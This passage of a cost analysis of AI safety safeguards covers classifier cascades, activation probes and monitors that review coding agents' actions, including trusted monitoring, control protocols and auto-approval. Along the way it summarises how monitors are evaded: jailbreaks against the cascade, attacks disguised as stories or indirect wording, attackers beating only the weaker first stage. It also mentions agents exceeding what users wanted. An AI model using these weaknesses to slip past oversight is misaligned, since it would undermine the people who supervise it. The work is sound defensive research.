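| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

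The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the prompt that produced it. Attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt as with the previous generation, but the classifier cost 50% more to run.

That increase is hard to reconcile with the 2025 figures. Cunningham and colleagues attribute it to checking answers with a Haiku-sized model instead of a smaller one, yet answers made up only 3% of the tokens in the earlier sample. For their explanation to hold on the same traffic, checking an answer token must cost at least 16 times as much as checking a prompt token. This is possible, because a classifier can read a prompt in one pass but has to read an answer in small batches as the model writes it, which uses chips less efficiently. The classifier can also reuse its earlier work on a long conversation, which makes the prompt cheaper to check. Whatever the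 reason, the costs in the table are not quite comparable with the list-price estimate behind the 23.7%.

The second design, a cascade, runs a classifier that needs little compute on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Because the first stage escalates exchanges instead of refusing them, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. The final design replaces the first classifier with a probe, which adds almost no compute because it reads activations that the guarded model has already computed. The system scores an escalated exchange by averaging the probe's score with the second classifier's, with slightly more weight on the probe. The average works better than either score alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

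### How a cascade saves money

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an intermediate study from 2025, give the formula for the cost of a cascade:

C = c₁ + f × c₂

The two-stage cascade costs an average of c₁ + f × c₂ per exchange, where c₁ is the cost of running the first stage on an exchange, c₂ is the cost of running the second, and f is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. The first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of exchanges. With c₂ set to 1, the total is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, and the first stage accounts for about 77% of it.

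The cascade therefore uses 43% as much compute as running the second classifier on everything, and most of that compute goes to the first stage. Halving the first stage's compute would save 38% of the total, while halving the share of traffic it escalates would save only 12%. The probe made such a difference because it brought c₁ close to zero. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total falls to about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything.

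The published costs fit this formula closely. Dividing the cascade's 27.8 by 0.433 and the final system's 3.5 by 0.055 both give about 64. Running the second classifier on all traffic would thus cost about 64 on the table's scale, compared with 150 for the older exchange classifier. By this reckoning, a newer model and more efficient software together cut the cost by a factor of about 2.3, and the cascade cut it by about the same factor again, to 27.8. Cunningham and colleagues credit the updated classifier with a threefold reduction, which would put the cascade at about 22 instead of 27.8. The fit is also close enough to suggest that they calculated some of the costs from escalation rates instead of measuring them.

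The probe saved more compute in the laboratory than in real use. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than the classifier alone, with a hundredth of the compute. On real traffic, 5.5% of exchanges are escalated to the classifier, which cuts compute about eighteenfold. The recorded attackers had been working against other systems, so the laboratory result is also little guide to how well the probe handles people trying to fool it.

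The formula doesn't account for attackers exploiting the cascade. Exchanges that pass the first stage never reach the second, so an attacker only has to beat the first, weaker check. To address this, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal collection, which determined the 10% escalation rate. A developer could reduce computation by raising the threshold, but would notice the lost protection only after an attack.

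Delay is a smaller concern. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that small classifiers can read a prompt in parallel with the main model, so they need not delay the first word of the answer. Two-stage systems delay only the few exchanges they escalate.

### Two refusal rates for the older system

Cunningham and colleagues say the earlier system refused 0.38% of production traffic. In their own comparison, the rate was 0.073% for the last generation, but the two figures come from different systems and different kinds of measurement.

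In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the 2025 system, which covered chemical weapons, produced 19 more refusals than the unguarded model. Anthropic found that this increase of 0.38 percentage points was not statistically significant. The rebuilt version used a smaller output classifier and also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused 0.073% of real traffic in its first week of use.

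The threshold is the more likely cause of the lower figure. Cunningham and colleagues allowed the rebuilt system to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat conversations, whereas the limits in 2025 were between 0.5% and 5%, depending on the test set. Wider coverage cannot explain the lower figure, because when Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the full range of weapons, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of production traffic.

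The final system's apparent progress depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but measured from 0.073%, the drop is 32%. The final system also refuses more traffic than either of the two designs just before it, and about 40% more than the cascade.

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which a safeguard scores live traffic without acting on the result. Anthropic ran the final system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it. On a service with 100 million prompts a day, 0.05% would be 50,000 flags a day. Some of the flagged exchanges in the shadow deployment may have been real requests for help with a weapon, so 0.05% is an upper limit on wrongful refusals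 in that month's traffic.

### From 3.5% to 1%

Taken as a share of the earlier 23.7%, the final system's 3.5% comes to about 0.8% of the cost of serving the model, close to the 1% that Anthropic announced. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 23.7% is relative to the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the 1% is relative to that of Claude Opus 4.0, which had five times Sonnet's list price. If prices reflect computing costs, 1% of the cost of running Opus 4.0 would be about 5% of the cost of running Sonnet 4.5, the model that the system guarded.

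List prices provide a separate check on the overhead. The second stage is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, which costs $1 per million input tokens. Reading 5.5% of exchanges, at the 2025 average length, would cost 0.11 cents when averaged over all exchanges served. The exchange itself would cost 6.7 cents on Sonnet 4.5 and 33.5 cents on Opus 4.0, so the overhead would be 1.6% on Sonnet and 0.3% on Opus.

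These estimates run from 0.3% to 5%, depending on the method and on the model that the classifiers guard. For a model as expensive as Opus 4.0, 1% is a reasonable and perhaps cautious figure. For a model in Sonnet's price class, 1% to 5% is a safer estimate. Even 5% is only about a fifth of the first generation's overhead, so the saving is large whichever estimate is right.

### How well the final system resists attack

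Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, the lowest of the four systems.

One vulnerability is too few to support a ranking. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would have turned up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the cascade's rate, the expected number is 1.7, which is too close to one to distinguish. The evidence does show that Anthropic made the safeguard about 29 times cheaper with no sign that it became easier to beat, a weaker claim than a ranking but one that matters more for cost.

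The test conditions also changed. Anthropic raised the top bounty to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and began giving participants practice questions with marking guides. Better-informed attackers with more to gain should find more vulnerabilities, so these changes probably make the later systems look worse than they are. The guarded models changed too, and a newer Claude may refuse more by itself. Cunningham and colleagues think this had little effect, because earlier work found that a guarded system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers.

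A stronger reason for caution, given in a footnote to the paper, is that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. No participant in the programme found a single attack on the cascade that drew fully detailed answers to every question. A clean bounty result therefore doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak, and the final system's clean result came from less than half as many attempts as the cascade's.

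### What the compute figures leave out

Anthropic measured all of this itself, on its own traffic. The published version of the second-generation paper went through review for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but reviewers cannot inspect a company's traffic or bills. The refusal rates are the most reliable numbers because they are based on real events on a large service. The cost figures are weaker because Anthropic gives only ratios. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say that they withheld architectural details for commercial reasons and that some of their costs are illustrative. Without FLOPs per token for either the classifiers or the models, an outsider cannot work out how much the same safeguard would add to another company's costs.

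An average over all traffic also does not show which users are refused most often. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The journalist Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic later cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% because too many were false alarms. The 0.05% figure measured on Sonnet 4.5 is therefore not a safe estimate for newer models, or for a service whose customers are mostly biologists.

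A safeguard also protects only the traffic it runs on. In a second article, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Constantin wrote that a setting meant for internal use had switched off the weapons classifiers on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people, most of them contractors, generated some 133 million exchanges there without blocking or logging. Anthropic later had a newer Claude model read every message they had sent. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. The fault seems to have done little harm, but Anthropic had to find it, fix it and search a year of records, and overhead percentages don't include that work. A similar but smaller fault in the first bounty programme's software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged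 an answer.

The classifiers also need regular updates. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties that ran between April and September on its biological-weapons classifiers. The comparison covered three generations of production classifiers. Each new generation needs fresh training data, new thresholds and more testing, so Anthropic has to repeat what look like one-time costs in a single paper.

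*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another check Anthropic has added, in which Claude writes a short safety assessment of each conversation after it responds. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the assessments caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, while flagging 1% of harmless conversations. That 1% is 20 times the share of traffic that the final classifier system flags, and would be far too high for automatic refusals. Anthropic instead uses the assessments to find misuse that its other checks miss and to decide what people should review, so they also take up reviewers' time.

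Development labour is probably the largest unpublished cost. The second-generation paper has 29 authors. If they spent an average of three months each on the project, at $500,000 a year per person including overheads (both figures are guesses), their time cost about $3.6 million. A 1% compute overhead would cost that much in a year if the annual bill for running the model were $360 million. A company with a much smaller service would spend far more on building such a safeguard than on running it.

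## Probes that read a model's internal activations

Probes like the one in Anthropic's final safeguard reuse the guarded model's own activations. Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, the developer of the Beam models, have published detailed accounts of probes designed to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. In both cases the computation costs almost nothing, but the training, hardware and false alarms cost more.

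### How a linear probe works

A linear probe takes a token's d activations at one layer, where d is the model's width, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the function that turns reward-model scores into probabilities in RLHF. Developers fit w and b to examples labelled harmful or harmless, without changing the guarded model.

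A probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation, so it takes 2d FLOPs per token on one layer of width d and 2Ld on all L layers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate this for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. For 46 layers of width 4,096, the probe takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 FLOPs per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion FLOPs per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

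Both dimensions appear too low. Google's configuration for Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, which raises the probe's count to about 667,000 FLOPs. The separate classifier still takes 12,000 times as many, and the probe adds only about 0.001% to the 54 billion FLOPs the guarded model uses per token.

Such ratios overstate a service's savings, because a small classifier already adds little to the cost of running a large model. In its 2025 study of cheaper monitors, Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. By the 2N rule, that classifier would add about 2% to the computing bill, so replacing it with a probe could save at most about that much.

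### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on its public service. The paper covers only users' prompts, not the model's answers.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. A simple linear probe missed 99% of the long attacks because it averages its scores over all tokens, and a harmful request in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code barely changes the average. A version that smoothed the scores and used the highest one missed 2%, but it flagged 14% of harmless long prompts, because a longer text gives more chances for a stray high score.

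Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that passes each token's activations through a small neural network, takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average. They compared it with Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers. They measured a weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Weighted error | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
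|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 33.9% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% | 1.1% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

According to the paper's text, one of its probes outperforms every language model, but in its results table Flash and Pro both have lower error than any probe. The margins of error are wide, so it is fair to call the best probes comparable to the language models.

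The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the Flash classifier. Checking every prompt with a model as large as the one it guards could roughly double a service's cost, so the probe adds less than about 0.01%.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the uncertain ones in between to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were again wide. Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost level.

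According to the paper, a cascade that beats Flash costs roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash. This is lower than the deferral rates imply. If all prompts cost the same to check, deferring 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash, and deferring about 3%, the rate given in an appendix, would cost about a thirty-third. The fiftieth may describe a cascade that defers fewer prompts and only just beats Flash, or the deferred prompts may be shorter than average. On a service where checking every prompt with Flash would double the bill, the cascade would add between 2% and 8%, which is hundreds of times the cost of the probe alone.

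### Costs outside the Gemini ratio

The 10,000-fold ratio covers running the probe but not training it. Training a probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones, because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory. For a model with a width of 5,000 that stores each number in two bytes, a single million-token prompt produces 10 gigabytes of activations at one layer. The new designs largely avoid this expense. The better ones had errors of 2.5–2.6% when trained only on short prompts, compared with 2.38% for a probe also trained on long ones.

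Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies of each probe from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 designs. Security experts collected and labelled the short attacks. These are fixed costs, but a developer has to repeat at least some of this work for each new model, because a probe is fitted to one model's activations.

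The probes also did not solve the problem of attackers who adapt. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as stories, and used AlphaEvolve to improve Gemini's instructions. The share of single attempts that got past the monitor and drew a harmful answer rose from 20% to 26%. Letting the attacker learn from its failures worked no better than simply trying again. If all requests were equally easy to disguise, ten independent attempts at 26% each would succeed at least once 95% of the time. Some requests are harder to disguise, so the true figure is lower. Kramár and colleagues still conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

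### Running a probe inside a serving engine

Companies run language models with serving engines, programs that process tokens from many users in one batch to keep the chips busy. The mix of users changes at every step, so a probe needs a reliable record of which activations belong to which user. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that keeps this record for vLLM, a widely used engine.

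The library can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe returns its result before the model continues, so it can stop an answer early, but it delays the model. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model without delaying it, but its warning may come too late. Khatri tested this trade-off with a deliberately slow probe that took about twice as long per token as the model. Running the probe inline cut output by 53%, while running it asynchronously did not slow output but missed about half of the activations.

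In a test on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, running on a laptop processor, probes of normal speed added too little overhead to distinguish from random variation. Eight small inline probes took 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the model's 47 milliseconds. On a GPU that produces a token every 10 milliseconds, the same delay would be 13% of that time, although a GPU could also run the probes faster. The library also requires developers to turn off CUDA graphs, a feature that speeds up vLLM on GPUs, and Khatri does not measure the resulting slowdown.

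### Reflection AI's probe for Beam

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measured the Iris Cyber Probe under a realistic load on a version of Beam with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are active for each token. The probe reads one layer, compresses its 5,120 activations to 64 numbers, and uses them to update a memory of 128 numbers, so that each score also reflects the earlier conversation. The probe uses about 688,000 FLOPs per token, or 0.0015% of what Beam uses.

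Most of the effort went into the training data. Alfano and colleagues collected about 52,000 traces, or records of AI agents at work, and used a language model to divide them into about a million chunks, each a single request, action or explanation. A language model then labelled each chunk in several steps. Running Beam once over the 2.1 billion tokens of training data would take about 68 hours on one H100 chip, by the 2N rule and at the speed assumed earlier. That would cost $135 at $2 an hour. The labels probably cost far more. Even at one cent each, which is a guess, they would cost about $10,000. Neither figure includes staff time or the automated attacks that produced many of the traces.

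For their main result, Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with Kimi K3, a much larger language model that read the text of each chunk and its context. They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless traces in a validation set, then tested both monitors on new traces.

| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
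| Harmful traces detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless traces flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe's 20-point advantage is in locating the harm within a session, which matters to a company that wants to block one step and let the rest of the session continue. For a company that only wants to know which sessions to review, the advantage is 1.5 points. This smaller advantage widens at a stricter setting. With thresholds set to flag at most 1% of harmless validation traces, the probe detected 80% of harmful traces and Kimi K3 detected 65%.

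The test also favoured the probe, which was trained on a million labels produced by the same process as the test labels. Kimi K3 was given only a written policy and one call per chunk. On a separate benchmark of single requests, the probe detected slightly more harmful ones than Kimi K3 (79% against 76%) but flagged nearly twice as many harmless ones (5.7% against 2.9%).

The validation traces were deliberately difficult. The thresholds flagged 5% of the harmless ones, which would be too many for a public service, but only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users. Kimi K3, which scored whole sessions rather than monitoring them continuously, flagged one of those sessions (0.03%).

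### What the extra GPU adds

Alfano and colleagues report that the probe reduced Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 users at once. Beam ran on four GPUs in this test, and the probe ran on a fifth. Output in runs without the probe drifted by up to 1.4%, so the 0.6% may be noise. However, the fifth GPU increases the hardware by 25%. Combined with the 0.6% loss of output, this raises the hardware cost per token by 25.8% (1.25/0.994 = 1.258).

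Running the probe on one of Beam's own four GPUs reduced output by 4.8%, which raises the cost per token by 5.0%. This option is therefore about five times cheaper for a deployment of this size, even though its published loss is larger. However, users wait 385 milliseconds for the first token instead of 288.

Running more copies of Beam lowers the percentage overhead only if one probe GPU can serve several copies. A service that runs 100 copies, each with its own probe GPU, needs 100 GPUs in addition to the 400 that run the model, so the overhead is still 25.8%. If the loss of output stayed at 0.6%, a probe GPU that served n model GPUs would raise the cost per token by (1 + 1/n)/0.994 − 1.

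| Model GPUs per probe GPU | Copies of Beam | Added cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (measured) | 1 | 25.8% |
| 8 | 2 | 13.2% |
| 16 | 4 | 6.9% |
| 32 | 8 | 3.7% |
| 64 | 16 | 2.2% |

Running the probe on a separate GPU becomes cheaper than sharing the model's GPUs once the separate GPU serves about 23 model GPUs, or six copies of Beam. One GPU has enough computing power for this, since at 400 trillion FLOPs per second it could in principle score more than 500 million tokens per second. But the activations also have to reach it from other machines in time, and Alfano and colleagues tested only one copy of Beam per probe GPU.

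The measured 5% is the safer figure for now, though the overhead could be somewhat higher, because the loss from sharing reached 8% at some other numbers of users. Even 5% is more than 3,000 times the 0.0015% that the FLOP count implies. Most of the overhead must come from moving data, scheduling and holding back tokens until their scores arrive, which a FLOP count doesn't include.

### Catching what the model would have refused

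A probe that flags a request adds no protection if the model would have refused it anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how often this happens. He wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three ways, from blunt to indirect, keeping the aim the same. Gemma 4 31B, a recent open model from Google, was given eight tries at each version and answered 12 of the blunt ones and 340 of the indirect ones at least once. Most of these answers were harmful.

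Karne then tested seven monitors, including two probes, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats. Every monitor flagged refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4 depending on the monitor and the wording. A linear probe flagged 67% of the indirect requests that the model refused and 21% of those it answered. This came to about 277 requests, but the model refused about 206 of these anyway. The probe's overall detection rate was therefore 43%, but it reduced the number of indirect requests that the model answered by 21%, from 340 to about 269.

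This is likely because the model and the probe rely on the same signal. Karne found that the model's internal measure of harm fell as the wording became softer and was lowest for the requests the model answered. A probe that reads this measure therefore tends to fail when the model does. The text monitors had the same weakness, so adding a second monitor helped little when the pair was held to the same false-alarm rate.

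Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared probes with the models' own refusals. They tested 15 open models on prompts reworded to disguise harmful requests or to make harmless ones look alarming. The typical model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the user's request caught 31.5% of the harmful prompts, and a classifier given only the text caught 32.7%.

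Reading the activations just before the reply worked better and caught 44%. But at that point the activations largely reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so the probe is a weak check on the model's own judgement. Part of its advantage also came from how Mishra and colleagues counted refusals, which was to search replies for standard phrases. In an audit of 135 replies counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words.

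A probe that performs only as well as the model's refusals can still be useful, because the two may catch different prompts. A company would use both, so the probe could catch harmful requests that the model answered, though it would also add false alarms. Both papers also used small research probes, trained on 3,000 prompts by Karne and on at most 4,000 by Mishra and colleagues, while Reflection AI used a million labelled chunks.

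Refusals cannot inflate the result of one test in the Beam study. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, had made 15,507 attempts on Beam, and 1,282 had succeeded. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, the probe flagged all but 87, which would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. This is much stronger evidence of added protection than the 93.1%. But Shade had never been run against the probe, so it could not adapt to it, and at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful goals it pursued. The Gemini results suggest that an attacker who could keep trying against the probe would do better.

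Handling false alarms may cost more than running the probe. On a service that receives 100 million ordinary prompts a day, a threshold that flags 1% of them would flag a million a day. A cascade that rechecks flagged prompts could clear most of these, but it would not catch indirect requests that the probe failed to flag.

Better training data may help with indirect requests. Karne retrained one of the text monitors on harmful and harmless requests, each in all three wordings. The monitor then caught 89% of the indirect requests that the model answered, up from 24%. It also raised more false alarms on harmless questions that contain violent words, such as how to kill a computer process. Karne did not try the method on probes, but it would raise their training cost and not their cost per token.

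## A second model that reviews an agent's work

A probe produces only a score. Judging whether an AI agent should have deleted a set of files usually requires reading what the user asked for and what the agent had already done, and a second language model can do this. At each step, an agent reads the results so far, writes some reasoning and takes an action, such as running a command. The record of all the steps is its transcript.

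If the second model reviews the transcript after the agent has finished, it adds computation but no delay, and it comes too late to stop a harmful action. If it instead has to approve each action before it takes effect, it can stop a harmful one, but the agent has to wait for each decision, which adds delay as well as computation.

### What a review costs

The overhead of either kind of review, relative to the cost of running the agent alone, is roughly

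s × p × (R / A) + h

where s is the share of sessions reviewed and p is the reviewer's price per token relative to the agent's. R and A are the tokens that the reviewer and the agent process in a session, and h is the cost of human time spent on flagged sessions, as a share of the agent's cost. The example below weights tokens by price, again assuming that writing one costs five times as much as reading one. It also assumes that rereading a token costs a tenth as much as reading it for the first time, because the provider can store, or cache, the earlier computation.

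Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and in each one writes 400 tokens and gets back 1,600 tokens of results. It reads 80,000 new tokens and writes 20,000. It also rereads the growing transcript at every step, which comes to about 2.4 million cached tokens. Its weighted total is

A = 80,000 + 5 × 20,000 + 0.1 × 2,400,000 = 420,000.

A reviewer that reads the finished transcript once and writes a 2,000-token report has R = 100,000 + 5 × 2,000 = 110,000. If it reviews every session at the same price per token as the agent, it adds 110,000/420,000, or 26%, to the agent's cost. A reviewer that approves each action rereads the transcript so far 50 times. If it writes 100 tokens each time, R is 365,000 with caching and about 2.5 million without it.

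| Added cost, before human time | Reviewer as large as the agent | Reviewer at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|
| One review after the session | 26% | 2.6% |
| Review before each action, with caching | 87% | 8.7% |
| Review before each action, without caching | 600% | 60% |

Under the 2N rule, one review by an equally large model would add 102%, because it gives reading and writing the same weight and treats cached rereading as free. The 26% figure is closer to what a customer would pay at list prices.

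Human time can easily cost more than running a cheap reviewer. At $3 per million new input tokens, the agent's session costs $1.26. An engineer who costs $500,000 a year, the figure assumed earlier for Anthropic's staff, costs about $250 an hour. If the reviewer flags 1% of sessions and the engineer spends ten minutes on each flag, human time adds 42 cents, or 33%, to the cost of each session. A developer who already uses a small reviewer would therefore save more by reducing false alarms than by switching to an even smaller reviewer.

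### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. These agents can reach some of the company's systems, including the code behind its safeguards. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session within 30 minutes of it ending. It reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and the results of its commands. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups, is not monitored.

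Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 of them, or seven a day, set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security staff. Many of those alerts came from red-teaming, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. If there were 20 million sessions and each alert took an engineer an hour, the engineers' time would have cost $250,000, or about a cent per session. The monitor's computing would have cost $6.6 million if the sessions resembled the worked example and the monitor cost $3 per million new input tokens.

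The low number of alerts may mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed misbehaviour. Tarre reports that the monitor caught every incident employees had reported, and others they had not. But OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

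Tarre's account doesn't say how much compute the monitoring used. Five months later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a newer and broader monitoring system used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covered. Activation classifiers check every token the model generates and pass suspicious activity to a series of automated investigators, each using more compute than the last. The system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of one called Sol use tools. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI suspected of having critical hacking abilities, it covers all tool use.

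The 20% applies only to the inference being monitored. OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing that is, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so monitoring could add much less than 20% to the company's total. The percentage is also lower for a whole training run, because updating the weights takes computation too. For Olmo 3 Think, generating attempts took about 71% of the GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. With the same split, monitoring that added 20% to the computation for inference would add about 14% to the run.

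A figure of 20% is high for a cascade whose first stage reads activations. Suppose the classifiers add the 5% that Reflection AI measured when its probe shared Beam's chips, and a full investigation takes as much computation as the activity it investigates. The remaining 15% would then mean that investigators examine 15% of all activity. Both assumptions are guesses, and OpenAI has not published its escalation rate, but they suggest that most of the money goes on the later stages. OpenAI gives no detection rate with the 20%, which it calls a current estimate. It adds that the cost varies substantially between workloads, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

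False alarms also became more expensive. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing a run on 10,000 chips for an hour would waste $20,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, about 80 times the cost of an hour of an engineer's time. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly to extend the monitoring and partly to secure its research systems. The 20% figure includes neither kind of delay.

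In September, OpenAI extended monitoring to customers' use of its models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the monitoring covers all tool use by the released model, "with significant compute cost", but gives no number. The overhead on a public service could differ considerably from 20%, because customers' tasks are unlike training runs.

### Choosing a reviewer to trust

If a developer worries that an agent might be deceptive, the model reviewing its work might be deceptive too. Trusted monitoring addresses this by having a weaker model that is believed to be safe review the work of a stronger model that is not assumed to be. It is usually part of a control protocol, a set of rules for which work gets reviewed, which model or person reviews it, and what happens when something is flagged. The protocol is meant to keep the whole system safe even if the stronger model is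 trying to cause harm. Researchers studying these protocols call the cost of such oversight the "control tax" and have begun to estimate it, notably in *Control Tax* (Terekhov, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

In the cost formula, a weaker reviewer lowers p but may raise h, because it will probably misjudge more cases and leave more to people. OpenAI's March monitor instead used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then a current model. That should help the monitor follow complicated work, but a reviewer so similar to the agents it reviews could share their faults.

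### Approving actions in a commercial product

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve most commands and file changes. In auto mode, a model approves them instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design that keeps every term of the cost formula small. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the user's project, skip review. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews the rest, including shell commands and anything that reaches the internet. It first outputs a single token, to block or allow the action, and reasons at length only if that token is to block. The second step reuses nearly all of the first step's cached computation.

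The reviewer also reads much less than the agent. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic chose this mainly for safety, so that neither the agent nor hostile text in a web page could persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also greatly reduces the overhead. In the worked example, the overhead of a reviewer priced like the agent would fall from 87% to about 6% if half the actions skipped review and each command took 200 tokens, not counting the reviewer's own instructions.

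Anthropic has not published the reviewer's actual overhead. *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the reviewer may have a small effect on token use, cost and delay. In August 2026 the company stopped charging most subscribers for the reviewer's tokens. This is consistent with a small cost, but it could equally be a way to get more people to use the reviewer.

The second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. It also raised the miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the second stage could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

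A 17% miss rate looks better when compared with that of the users the reviewer replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests they see. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for auto mode. Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests blocked it only about 5% of the time. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers would be with their own files. Even so, the gap is so wide that auto mode would probably still block more dangerous commands than developers would.

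Auto mode may therefore reduce overhead compared with having a person approve every action, since it saves human time and catches more, but it adds overhead compared with running the agent without any approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers the same trade-off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of Codex's restricted workspace.

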